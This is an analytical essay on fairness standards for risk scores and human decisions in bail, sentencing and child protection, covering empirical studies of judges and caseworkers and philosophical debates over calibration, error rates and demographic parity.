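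*One in Five*, a report by the Sentencing Project, which campaigns against mass imprisonment, compares arrests with victim surveys and self-reported offending. It concludes that higher arrest rates among people of color reflect more offending for certain violent crimes and, to a lesser extent, for property crimes. The National Academies' *Reducing Racial Inequality in Crime and Justice* (2023) also reports large racial differences in serious offending in the United States, as well as in victimisation, police stops and arrests. Corbett-Davies and Goel trace such differences to past social and economic discrimination, and argue that this history does not make an estimate of someone's current risk inaccurate.

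In Broward County, the corrected rearrest rates were 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white ones. For the true reoffending rates to be equal, the police would have to be about 1.4 times as likely to catch a Black reoffender as a white one. The estimates above for drug offences are well over that ratio. For violent offences, Corbett-Davies and Goel report rearrest rates of 21% and 12%, so the ratio would have to be about 1.75, but in the 16 states it was 0.75. Equal rates of drug offending are therefore quite believable, but equal rates of violent reoffending are hard to reconcile with this evidence, even though Florida was not among those states.

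A second response is to predict only arrests for violence. Corbett-Davies and Goel see no easy solution to the problem, but they report that practitioners often do this because they believe such arrests are a less distorted measure. In their study of violent incidents, Fogliato and colleagues list the usual arguments for relying on these arrests, including that police have less discretion over violent crime and that the racial make-up of people arrested for it roughly matches what victims report. This approach allows true base rates to differ, but it assumes that police catch about the same share of each group's violent reoffenders, so that the recorded ratio between the groups is about right.

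The same study shows that this may hold on average but not in every city. It also undermines the common assumption that arrest records overstate Black defendants' risk. If police in a state catch a smaller share of Black violent offenders than of other violent offenders, correcting the records would raise the estimated risk of Black defendants and take the court further from demographic parity. Biased records therefore support an argument for parity only if they overstate that risk, which is doubtful for violent crime. Violent rearrests are also rare, so a model has few cases to learn from.

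The third response is to get better outcome data before choosing a standard. It assumes only that someone can measure base rates, which is hard to do. Reports to the police miss most violent crime. Self-reports come mainly from studies of young people in a few places. Victims can describe only offenders they saw, and drug offences usually have no victim to ask. The FBI's incident records do not identify offenders, so no one can use them to find out how often a person reoffends.

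A court has to decide today's cases with the records it has, but it could publish its error rates under a range of assumptions about how many reoffenders in each group escape arrest, as Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova did for COMPAS. For a score that predicts drug arrests, the plausible range is so wide that the recorded gap between groups is weak evidence of who reoffends, and a court would do better not to detain anyone based on such a score.

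## Testing the decisions of judges

A judge who has never seen a risk score still has a selection rate and error rates, so both standards apply to judges as well as to software. Demographic parity is easy to check. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, studied 595,186 cases that 268 bail judges in New York City decided between 2008 and 2013. The judges released 76.7% of white defendants before trial and 69.5% of Black defendants. This raw gap of 7.2 percentage points means the courts failed demographic parity. About 96% of the judges released white defendants at a higher rate than Black defendants, so the gap did not come from a few harsh judges.

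A defender of the judges could reply that the Black defendants were riskier. Among those released, Black defendants were 6.6 percentage points more likely than white defendants to miss a court date or be arrested again. Comparing error rates would address this reply, but it requires knowing each defendant's outcome, and we can't observe what the people a judge detained would have done if released.

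### One missing number for each group

Suppose an auditor studies the invented court under its single threshold but sees only its decisions and what the released defendants did. In group A, the court released 625 people, and 100 of them reoffended. The auditor cannot tell which of the 375 people in jail would have reoffended, but can work out how many from the group's base rate. If the base rate is 40%, then 400 of the 1,000 people in group A would reoffend if released. The court released 100 of them, so the other 300 were in jail, along with 75 people who would not have reoffended.

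Arnold, Dobbie and Hull build their measure on this idea. They compare the groups' release rates among people who would behave the same way. The invented court released 87.5% of group A's harmless defendants and 96.4% of group B's, a gap of 8.9 points. It released 25% of group A's reoffenders and 66.7% of group B's, a gap of 41.7 points. To get a single figure, they average the gaps, weighting each by the share of defendants it covers:

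overall gap = (1 − *q*) × gap among the harmless + *q* × gap among reoffenders,

where *q* is the share of all defendants who would reoffend, here 35%. The result is 20.4 points, so most of the court's raw gap of 25 points remains among people who would have behaved alike.

The gap among harmless people is the difference in false positive rates, and the gap among reoffenders is the difference in false negative rates. The overall gap is therefore zero when both error rates are the same for both groups. It can also be zero when the two gaps cancel out, so an auditor should also check each gap separately.

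### Estimating base rates from lenient judges

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull still need the base rates, and to find them they use the way New York City assigns judges. In each of the city's five county courthouses, a supervising judge draws up a rota of day and night shifts, and a coordinator spreads the cases across the open courtrooms. Most defendants come before a judge shortly after arrest, so neither they nor the police can easily choose which one. The assignment is close to random among people who arrive at the same court at the same time. The researchers checked this and found that defendants' characteristics barely predicted how lenient their judge was.

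Judges on the same shifts therefore see roughly the same mix of defendants. If one judge released everyone, the share of her defendants who missed court or were arrested again would equal the base rate. No judge does this, but some come close, so the researchers estimate the base rate by extrapolating from the lenient judges to a release rate of 100%.

Suppose that several judges in the invented court detain group A's riskiest people first but differ in how many they detain. If a judge releases 75% of the group, 26.7% of those released reoffend, and if a judge releases 87.5%, 34.3% do. A straight line through these two points reaches 41.9% at a release rate of 100%. This is slightly above the true base rate of 40% because the real curve flattens as the release rate rises.

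Arnold, Dobbie and Hull drew the line in several ways. They define misconduct, their outcome, as missing a court date or being arrested again before the case closes.

| How they extended the pattern | Base rate, white | Base rate, Black | Gap in release rates among people who would behave alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points |
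| Flexible curve fitted near the most lenient judges | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points |

The raw gap was 6.8 points after they adjusted for court and time. They prefer the flexible curve, which gives the smallest estimate. By that estimate, 62% of the raw gap remains when comparing people who would behave alike, and the other 38% reflects different base rates.

This conclusion would hold even if the extrapolation were quite far off. If the white base rate is 34.6%, the Black base rate would have to be 51.6% for the gap to disappear. The records allow a rate of at most 53.6%, and that assumes every detained Black defendant would have missed court or been rearrested. An estimate that uses only judges who release about 90% of defendants, and fits no curve, puts the gap between 4 and 7 percentage points.

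### The error rates of New York's judges

With the base rates in hand, the citywide averages give a rough set of error rates, before any adjustment for court and time.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (detained) | 23% | 31% |
| Base rate | 35% | 44% |
| False positive rate | 14% | 18% |
| False negative rate | 59% | 53% |
| Predictive value | 61% | 67% |

Among defendants who would have stayed out of trouble, Black defendants were more likely than white ones to be in jail, and among those who would have got into trouble, white defendants were more likely than Black ones to be free. COMPAS had the same pattern in Broward County, and the judges can be defended in the same way, by comparing predictive values. The detained Black defendants were somewhat more likely than the detained white ones to have got into trouble if released, so by this measure the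 judges were, if anything, harder on white defendants.

The judges would not have reached demographic parity even with equal error rates. The base rates differ by 9 percentage points, and the judges' detention rate was only about 28 points higher for people who would get into trouble than for people who would not. With equal error rates, the gap in detention rates would be the product of these two differences, about 2.5 points.

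Conditional parity compares defendants with similar criminal records and charges, which might seem fairer to the judges. This adjustment cuts the raw gap from 6.8 to 5.2 points, and the gap among people who would behave alike by 0.7 points. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull argue that the adjustment hides part of what they want to measure. If judges give criminal records more weight than their predictive value justifies, and Black defendants have longer records, the extra weight puts more harmless Black defendants in jail. Comparing only people with similar records would remove this effect from the estimate.

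Mislabelled outcomes could also distort the estimate. If police rearrest Black defendants more readily than white defendants who behave the same way, the true gap in base rates is smaller than the recorded one, and the judges treated Black defendants worse than estimated. The result was similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, which depend less on the police. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court.

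About 87% of judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants who would have behaved alike. The size of the gap varied greatly, and it tended to be larger among stricter judges and those who were not newly appointed. A judge with a large gap in the first half of her cases usually had a large gap in the second half too, so it is possible to single out judges for attention. The researchers simulated release quotas by race, leaving aside whether such quotas would be lawful. Quotas for all judges, set using the researchers' measure, almost eliminated the gap, while quotas for only the fifth of judges with the largest gaps reduced it by 36%.

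They also simulated quotas that removed each judge's raw gap, which amounts to imposing demographic parity. The quotas overcorrected, leaving white defendants nearly 2 percentage points less likely to be released than Black defendants who would have behaved the same way. But the raw gaps ranked the judges in much the same order as the better measure, so a court system without usable outcome data could still use them to decide which judges to look at first.

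### The last person released

Another way to test judges is to look for a double standard rather than compare error rates. In 1957 the economist Gary Becker argued that someone who discriminates must act as if willing to pay for it. If a bank's loans to Black applicants earn more than its loans to white applicants, the bank may be rejecting Black applicants it would have accepted if they were white. For bail, the outcome test compares the riskiest people a judge releases from each group. If she uses one threshold for everybody, these people should be equally risky across groups.

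The test has to compare defendants at the margin, whom a slightly stricter judge would have detained. An average over all released defendants also includes infra-marginal ones, whom the stricter judge would still have released. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, identified the marginal defendants by comparing judges in Miami and Philadelphia, where cases are also assigned nearly at random.

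In an invented example, a strict judge releases 600 of her 1,000 white defendants, and police rearrest 90 of them. A slightly more lenient judge with 1,000 similar defendants releases 650, and police rearrest 112. The 50 extra releases led to 22 extra arrests, so the risk at the margin is 44%. Among Black defendants, the strict judge releases 550 and police rearrest 100, while the lenient judge releases 600 and police rearrest 111. The risk at the margin is 11 in 50, or 22%. The judges seem to tolerate twice as much risk from white defendants. An auditor who compared rearrest rates among all the defendants the lenient judge released would miss this, because the rates are 17% for white defendants and 18.5% for Black defendants.

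The real results resembled this example. White defendants at the margin of release were 22 to 23 percentage points more likely to be rearrested before their case closed than Black defendants at the margin. A simple comparison of averages suggested, if anything, bias against white defendants. Differences in type of crime or earlier offences explained almost none of the gap.

Arnold, Dobbie and Yang suspect that the cause is exaggerated stereotypes more than hostility. Both Black and white judges had the gap, and they found none for Hispanic defendants. The gap was also wider in Miami, where the judges in the study were trial judges who covered weekend shifts once or twice a year, than in Philadelphia, where bail judges do the job full time. Among the Miami judges, the least experienced had much larger gaps than the others. People who decide quickly, with little information and little practice,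 probably rely more on crude stereotypes about who is dangerous.

The arithmetic assumes that a lenient judge releases everyone a strict judge would release, plus some others. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull tested a version of this assumption on the New York records and rejected it. Judges who released the same share of defendants got noticeably different results, so some were better than others at picking whom to release. When the researchers allowed for this, the estimated risk at the margin was 65.1% for white defendants and 57.6% for Black defendants. This gap is much smaller than in Miami and Philadelphia and barely distinguishable from zero, but it is in the same direction.

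Their model also separates a double standard from statistical discrimination, in which judges apply one threshold to accurate predictions that differ by race. Both contributed to the gap in New York. The model also suggests that the signals judges rely on are about 30% noisier for Black defendants. This favoured Black defendants, because a judge who can learn little about a person relies more on the group's average risk, which was below the level at which judges detain. In simulations without a double standard, the gap between Black and white defendants who would behave alike reversed if judges became more lenient with Black defendants, and nearly disappeared if they became stricter with white defendants.

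### Whether a failed test means bias

Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2023), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, argue that the outcome test can mislead even if researchers know exactly how risky the people at the margin are. In their model, a judge releases someone when the person's risk is no higher than a cutoff made up of three parts:

cutoff = cost of detaining this person + judge's errors about this person's risk + judge's racial preference.

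Only the last part is racial bias in the usual sense, but the other two can vary between defendants of the same race. For example, detention does more harm to someone who would lose a job or leave children without a carer, and the American Bar Association recognises in its standards that detention can deprive families of support.

Suppose that half of the defendants of each race have children, and that a judge accepts a risk of up to 50% from parents and up to 30% from everyone else. White defendants' risks cluster around 50% and Black defendants' around 30%. If the judge became slightly more lenient, four of every five extra white releases would be parents, compared with one of every five extra Black releases. The average risk among these extra releases would be 46% for white defendants and 34% for Black defendants. The outcome test would therefore show a bias of 12 points against Black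 defendants, although the judge ignores race and parenthood is equally common in both groups.

Canay and colleagues prove that the test can also miss a judge's bias, or indicate bias against the wrong group. It is reliable if the cutoff depends only on the judge, the defendant's race and other facts that the researchers can adjust for. That is a strong condition for bail hearings, where judges may take almost anything into account.

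Peter Hull, one of the economists behind the New York study, replied to an earlier version of this argument in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* (2021). He defines racial bias differently, as any departure from accurate statistical discrimination. A judge is unbiased in this sense if some set of information, including race, would make her ranking of defendants an accurate prediction of misconduct, and she applies one threshold to all of them. If defendants of different races have unequal risk at the margin, the judge is biased under this definition, and researchers can conclude this without knowing what she saw or thought. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2020) issued a correction that made their own definition precise along the same lines.

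Hull also objects that the rival definition depends on listing everything the judge could have known. A judge might overlook some of the answers in a defendant's interview but predict accurately from the rest and apply one threshold. Measured against the full interview, her threshold seems to vary from person to person, so by Canay and colleagues' reasoning the test is uninformative about her. By Hull's definition she passes, which seems the better verdict on a judge who is merely inattentive.

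The judge who favours parents, however, is biased by Hull's definition, because she doesn't rank people by risk alone. Hull puts such cases in a residual category called biased beliefs, which includes judges who pursue a goal other than the one the law gives them. A judge can fail the test without acting on racial preferences, because systematic mistakes can also cause a failure, as the Becker Friedman Institute explains in its summary of his paper.

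The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about what should count as bias. On either view, a gap of 22 points at the margin means that the courts could have jailed the same number of people and had fewer rearrests by releasing more Black defendants and detaining more white ones. The gap does not show that a judge was prejudiced, and a court that wants to discipline someone would need other evidence.

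### A court can pass one test and fail another

The outcome test is closely related to calibration and the single threshold, while the measure used in New York is closely related to equal error rates. The example of the invented court shows how much they differ. Each rule in the table detains 500 people.

| Rule | Raw gap in release rates | Gap among people who would behave alike | Riskiest people released, A and B |
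|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 25 points against A | 20.4 points against A | 40% and 40% |
| Demographic parity | None | 3.9 points against B | 80% and 40% |
| Equalized odds | 3.5 points against A | None | 80% and 40% |

The court with one threshold passes the outcome test, but an auditor using the New York method would report a large gap against group A. If the court instead satisfies demographic parity or equalized odds, the outcome test points to bias against group B, because the court releases people from group A who are twice as risky as anyone it releases from group B. The two tests also conflict in real data. When Arnold, Dobbie and Hull simulated quotas that removed the New York gap between people who would behave alike, a double standard of 1.3 to 3.9 points remained at the margin.

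Officials can also pass the outcome test while treating innocent people very unequally. Hull describes a study of Texas traffic stops by Benjamin Feigenberg and Conrad Miller, in which the typical state trooper in effect chose whom to search at random among drivers with similar recorded characteristics, but searched minority drivers more often. If minority and white drivers carry contraband equally often, random searches find it equally often in both groups, so the troopers pass. But innocent minority drivers are more likely to be searched than innocent white drivers, so the false positive rates differ.

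### Replacing the judge with a rule

The same lenient judges let researchers compare human decisions with an algorithm's. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that predicts what New York defendants would do if released. The researchers could not evaluate the model's choices among all defendants directly, because those whom judges had detained have no recorded outcomes. One solution starts with the defendants whom lenient judges released, whose outcomes are known. The researchers remove those the model rates riskiest until the share still free matches a stricter judge's release rate. They then compare crime among the remaining defendants with crime among those the stricter judge released.

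In their simulations, following the model could reduce crime by up to 24.8% while detaining the same number of people, or reduce the jail population by 42% without increasing crime. They attribute much of the difference to judges who treat irrelevant details as informative.

The racial effects depended on how the researchers applied the model. They found that large gains were possible while significantly reducing the Black and Hispanic shares of the jail population. But if the model had ranked people by risk alone, it would have released slightly fewer Black defendants and slightly more Hispanic defendants than the judges did, according to an article in The American Conservative. The article also reports that the researchers could make the model release the same percentage of each racial group without losing much of its advantage.

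That last rule is demographic parity. In Broward County, parity increased violent crime by an estimated 9% compared with the best possible rule. But a court that replaced error-prone human decisions with a parity rule based on good predictions could still have less crime than it has now. The simulation does not show whether the error rates would be equal, since jail shares don't indicate who would have reoffended.

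### Judges who see a score

Most courts that use scores leave the decision to the judge. In their work on human oversight of algorithms, Dobbie and Yang describe the hope that a person will add private information and correct the algorithm's mistakes. Whether this discretion narrows or widens racial gaps depends on when judges override the score.

A Kentucky law that took effect in 2011 required judges to consider a defendant's risk level when setting bail and made release without money bail the default for people at low or moderate risk. Judges could depart from the default if they gave a reason. The economist Alex Albright found that the racial gap in initial bail decisions grew after the law took effect. Judges in counties with more white residents adopted the new default more readily. The same judge was also more likely to override it for a Black defendant at moderate risk than for a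 similar white defendant. Albright did not measure mistakes, but if moderate risk means the same thing for both groups, the overrides must have put a larger share of harmless Black defendants than of harmless white defendants under money bail.

In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a risk score that judges received when sentencing people for non-violent felonies. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the researchers found no robust fall in reoffending. This was partly because judges were often lenient with young defendants, whom the score rated as high risk, since many judges regard youth as a reason for mercy. The racial gap in sentences did not clearly change across the state, though there were signs that it widened in the courts that relied most on the score. Leniency towards the young probably limited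 the gap, because a score that penalises youth and prior arrests tends to rate more Black defendants as high risk. In Kentucky, by contrast, overriding the score added to the racial gap.

Judges may also interpret the same risk score differently for different people. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges sentenced invented defendants, with or without an estimate of their chance of reoffending. Without the estimate, judges would have jailed 59.5% of affluent defendants and 45.8% of poor ones. With it, they would have jailed 44.4% of affluent defendants and 61.2% of poor ones. The experiment varied wealth, not race, and judges may act differently with real defendants. Still, it suggests that judges may not use a score the same way for everyone, even if the score is equally accurate for everyone.

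Before-and-after comparisons like those in Kentucky and Virginia can mislead, because other things may change when the score is introduced. Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and their colleagues avoided this problem with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw the Public Safety Assessment in a random half of about 1,900 cases and decided the other half without it. The positive decision in this trial was requiring cash bail.

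Randomisation also solves part of the missing-outcome problem. Suppose that each half contains 1,000 people, and that the same unknown number in each would stay out of trouble if released without cash bail. If 500 of these people are released without bail in one half and 520 in the other, the second half must contain 20 fewer false positives. The researchers can therefore measure how much the score changed the number of false positives without knowing the total in either half. The same reasoning works for people who would get into trouble.

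The judge's decisions were about the same with and without the score, the racial differences in them hardly changed, and the judge made no fewer mistakes. The first analysis found suggestive evidence that the score made the judge stricter with risky men and more lenient with women, widening the gap between the sexes.

The later analysis also compared the judge with algorithms acting alone. Always following the score's recommendations would have led to more mistakes than the judge made, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who did not need it. This would have happened more often to non-white defendants than to white ones. Llama 3, an open language model released in 2024, also did worse than the judge when it decided from the case information, though current language models are much stronger and might not. The result for the score is less likely to become outdated.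 It seems to conflict with the New York simulations, possibly because the Wisconsin score is a short points system, while the New York model was far more flexible and trained on local data. The one county judge studied may also have been good at the job.

### Caseworkers in child protection

There is more evidence from child protection, where several agencies have tested scores on real cases. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, staff decide whether to investigate, and some agencies show them a predicted risk for the child. The positive decision is to investigate or, later, to remove the child from home. A false positive burdens a family that posed no danger, and a false negative leaves a child in danger.

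Racial gaps mostly narrowed or stayed the same. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment with 4,681 cases in a place where agencies investigated Black children far more often than other children with similar risk factors. When staff had access to the score, they investigated fewer Black children with low scores. Harm was higher among Black and Hispanic children when staff worked without the score, and access to it halved this racial gap. Black families therefore faced fewer needless investigations without more Black children being left unprotected.

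Rittenhouse (2026) found that a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reduced the gaps between Black and white children in decisions to investigate and in removals from home. An analysis of false positive and false negative rates suggests that both groups were better off. This evidence is unusual because it covers errors as well as decisions, and it suggests that staff had been making avoidable mistakes.

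Other studies found smaller effects. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomly gave supervisors a score for some of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others, and fewer children were reported to the agency again. They found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, compared 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting a risk tool reduced confirmed findings of maltreatment by about 1%. The reduction was concentrated among low-risk, Black and Hispanic children, with no significant change for white children.

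In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing their cases to find out how staff use a score. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. Eiermann and colleagues point out that researchers have said more about a score's fairness across a population than about what happens when a particular person reads it.

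This habit matters for both standards, and the same score could narrow or widen the gap in selection rates depending on which mistakes staff had been making. In the invented population, groups A and B have the same number of people in the low band, but A has three times as many in the high band. If staff had been investigating too many low-risk people from group A, taking low scores seriously would correct those mistakes and narrow the gap. If they had been overlooking high-risk people in both groups, taking high scores seriously would lead them to investigate far more people from group A than from group B. That would widen the gap, even as the false negative rates fell.

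## Moral arguments and public opinion

A score that narrows one gap between groups can widen another, and evidence about judges or caseworkers can't determine which gap matters more. Most moral arguments about this start from the principle that a court should treat like cases alike. That principle supports both sides of the COMPAS dispute, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains, because people disagree about what makes two defendants alike. It leads to equal error rates if defendants are alike when they would behave the same way after release, and to calibration and a single threshold if they are alike when the evidence shows the same risk. Supporters of demographic parity add that some differences between groups should not count, because injustice produced them.

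### Belief, action and the balance of errors

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the law professor Deborah Hellman argues that predictive value is the wrong test of fairness because it concerns what to believe, while fairness concerns how to act. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find against him if Bill sues. Her belief is the same in both trials, but a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful order to pay damages.

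A belief does not determine an action by itself, but predictive value can still matter to fairness. In Broward County, the same COMPAS score meant a lower risk for a woman than for a man, so a judge who relied on the score alone would have overestimated women's risk and treated them more harshly as a result. Hellman accepts that a test can be unfair if it is less accurate for one group, but she thinks the direction of the mistakes matters. She considers an exam that gives badly prepared men good grades less troubling than one that gives well-prepared men bad grades.

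Hellman proposes comparing the groups' ratios of false positive rate to false negative rate. William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer expresses how much worse a false conviction is than a false acquittal. If a court applied that maxim to white defendants but convicted Black defendants on the balance of probabilities, people would call it discrimination. Hellman suggests that a gap between the groups' ratios may reveal the same kind of double standard. For COMPAS, the ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

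But the ratio also depends on who is in each group. The invented court gave the two mistakes the same relative weight for everyone, yet its ratio was 0.5 for group A and 0.05 for group B. When the same court satisfied equalized odds, the ratios were equal, but it released 166 people in group A's high band and jailed everyone in group B's. Hellman recognizes that if police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, a court with unchanged standards would free far more people for each one it convicted.

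She therefore treats unequal ratios as a sign of possible unfairness, which gives officials a reason to spend more on checking their data and to ask whether the decision adds to an earlier injustice. This weaker claim is easier to defend. Unequal ratios are expected when recorded base rates are known to differ, so they are not much evidence of bias. But the gap shows how many harmless people would suffer if the records were wrong, which is a good reason to check them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King reach a similar position from the idea that a decision-maker should care equally about each group.

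### An equal risk for the innocent

Hellman cites a more direct argument from Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil, who hold that everyone should run the same risk of mistaken conviction. Applied to bail, the argument is that jailing someone who would not reoffend does him a serious, undeserved harm, and that a court that cannot avoid such harms should spread the risk of them equally among the people who don't deserve them. Defendants who would not reoffend should therefore run the same risk of jail, whatever group they belong to.

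The premises support equal risk for every harmless person, as well as equality between groups. When the invented court equalised its false positive rates at 10%, no harmless person had a 10% risk of being jailed. In group A, the risk was 80% in the high band and zero in the others. In group B, it was 100% in the high band, 20% in the medium band and zero in the low band. To give every harmless person the same risk, the court would have to jail people by lottery, jail everybody, jail nobody or know in advance who will do harm.

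The argument supports equal false positive rates only if there is a reason to care more about inequality between groups than within them. Hellman limits her concern to legally protected groups. One possible reason is that people who face extra risk in court because of their race often face it from police, landlords and employers too, so the harms accumulate. This is a serious reason, but because it concerns disadvantage, it would support a lower false positive rate for the disadvantaged group at least as well as an equal one. It also gives little support for closing a gap in which men have the higher false positive rate.

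It is also harder to define a mistake at a bail hearing than at a trial. A defendant on trial either committed the crime or did not, but a defendant at a bail hearing has not yet done what the court fears. The philosopher David Gray Grant, who defended a revised version of equalized odds in 2023, defines mistakes by facts that are already settled when the court decides. For detention, the relevant fact is a person's real risk, which may differ from the risk that the evidence suggests. His version requires that, among people whose real risk is low enough for release, each group has the same chance of being jailed.

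The invented court would pass this test if everyone's real risk matched their band, because it used a single threshold and released everyone below 50%. But the 375 people in group A's high band might really be 300 people with a 90% risk and 75 with a 40% risk. The score would still be calibrated, since 300 of the 375 would reoffend. Yet the court would jail 75 people from group A whose real risk was below its 50% threshold, and no such people from group B.

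Grant calls the likely cause "evidentiary unfairness". Disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, so a man from a poor neighbourhood who is very unlikely to reoffend may have no way to show it. This seems to be the best argument for comparing error rates, because it explains why a calibrated score and a uniform threshold can still wrong people, without implying that a court is unfair if it judges everyone's risk correctly. Its practical drawback is that an auditor can't apply the test directly, because nobody can observe a defendant's real risk. The argument also supports gathering better evidence about individuals rather than setting a different threshold for each group.

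### People with labelled coins

The best-known argument against equal error rates, from the philosopher Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), uses an example with coins. Each person receives a random coin and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The coins are biased, and each is labeled with its probability of landing heads. A predictor uses that probability as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other predictor could be expected to do as well.

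Suppose that room 1 has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, and that room 2 has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. The coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, so 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads. If predicting heads is the positive decision, the results are as follows.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
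| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Hedden lists eleven statistical standards, and his predictor of coin flips in two rooms violates all of them except calibration. The ten it violates include demographic parity and equal error rates. Hedden argues that the predictor is perfectly fair, and that a perfectly fair predictor cannot violate a genuine requirement of fairness, so none of the ten is a requirement. Unequal base rates, the usual source of conflict between such standards, do not explain the violations, because the two rooms have equal base rates. The violations are an example of infra-marginality, since they occur because the coins in room 1 have probabilities of heads further from 0.5 and are therefore easier to predict.

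Hedden argues that attaching rewards and penalties to the predictions would not make the predictor unfair. This answers the possible objection that the predictions are harmless because nobody acts on them. If everyone predicted to get heads spent a night in a cell, 4 in 10 of the people in room 2 who get tails would be locked up, compared with 3 in 10 in room 1. Someone from room 2 who is locked up by mistake is unlucky, but it is hard to see how he has been treated worse because of his room.

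Hedden claims only that the ten standards are not necessary for fairness. He allows that violating one may be evidence of unfairness, and that calibration may not be sufficient for fairness. He also writes mainly about predictors. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues that only a decision system can be fair or unfair, because decisions rather than predictions affect people's lives. On either view, a court that accepted everything Hedden proves would still have to ask whether its detentions are fair.

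*What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey of the debate, describes Robert Long's view that procedural fairness requires calibration and does not depend on differences in error rates. But Long also argues that a decision-maker should give equal weight to the harm that errors do to each group, and should set different thresholds if the same mistake harms one group more. If a week in jail is more likely to make a poor defendant lose his job, a court that followed Long could require a higher risk before jailing him.

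### Are defendants like coins?

Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike a room, affects people's lives and has been a basis of oppression. His critics argue that these differences undermine his conclusion. *Algorithmic Fairness*, the Stanford entry, describes the disagreement as partly about method, since Hedden assumes that what is true of artificial groups is also true of social ones.

In *People are not coins* (2022), Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues argue that a fairness result about labelled coins does not carry over to defendants, because the two kinds of prediction are morally different and may require different standards. The label describes the person's own coin, whereas a risk score describes how other people with similar records behaved.

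This difference is real, but it may not be enough to restore the case for equal error rates. Suppose the coins had no labels and the predictor knew only which mint had made each one. Someone whose coin nearly always landed tails could then be locked up because the mint's other coins usually landed heads. He could fairly complain that he was judged by other people's coins. But if chance still decided who went to which room, his complaint would have nothing to do with the room. It would be a complaint about groups only if people in one room were more likely to have coins from a mint whose other coins were a misleading guide to theirs, which is Grant's evidentiary unfairness.

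Grant's version of equalized odds also correctly counts the predictor in Hedden's original case as fair. If predictions are checked against each coin's bias at the time of the prediction, the predictor classifies everyone correctly, so both error rates are zero in both rooms. The coin case is therefore a strong objection to comparing error rates based on what people later do, but not to comparing them based on people's real risk.

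Seth Lazar and Jake Stone hold that a model is unfair if it predicts less well for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably harming its predictions for others. The unfairness matters more when past injustice caused the poor predictions. In Hedden's case, nobody could improve the predictions for room 2, because the labels already contain everything there is to know. In Broward County, COMPAS ranked Black and white defendants by risk about equally well, so on that evidence its unequal error rates would not make it unfair by Lazar and Stone's standard.

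Calibration has critics too. Lily Hu argues that unless a score predicts perfectly, calibrating it for one pair of groups will leave it miscalibrated for some other group their members belong to. COMPAS scores, for example, were roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. Hu concludes that nobody can truthfully claim that a score means the same thing regardless of a person's group. A defender can reply, as Benjamin Eva does, that only socially important groups matter. But Hedden's argument treats rooms and races alike, so he would need a separate reason to demand calibration for only some groups.

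### When injustice produced the base rates

Most philosophers who discuss these examples reject demographic parity for predictions because a perfect predictor would violate it when base rates differ between groups. The moral case for parity therefore depends on why the base rates differ. Ben Eidelson, in an abstract for the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (2020), observes that some objections to algorithms do not concern mistakes. If injustice has distributed merit unequally, a procedure that identifies merit more accurately also reproduces the injustice more faithfully.

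Hellman uses the term "compounding injustice" for treating a wrong done to someone as a reason to harm them further. If prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts the abuse against them may be predicting accurately, but it compounds the injustice. The same reasoning applies if one group's higher base rate of reoffending comes from bad schools. A supporter of demographic parity must also argue that courts should not compound injustice, and that equal detention rates are the way to avoid it.

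In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2021), Corinna Hertweck, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi tested a principle about when decisions should satisfy demographic parity. In its most natural version, the principle requires parity exactly when unjust social conditions or faulty measurement caused the groups to differ in the facts used for prediction. They gave two counterexamples and concluded that the justice or injustice of those differences is not enough to determine whether to impose parity.

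The principle is too simple for detention, as the invented court shows. Under parity, the court chooses by lot which of group A's high-band defendants to release, so one who went to an excellent school is as likely to be released as one who went to a terrible one. Compared with the single threshold, parity jails 125 more people from group B, some of whom may also have gone to terrible schools. It also releases 50 more reoffenders overall, and their victims may have suffered the same injustice. Hellman's parole example suggests a more precise remedy, disregarding the abuse or the schooling for anyone who experienced it, whatever their group. That would usually narrow the gap in detention rates without closing it, although victims would still bear the risk that the board chose to ignore.

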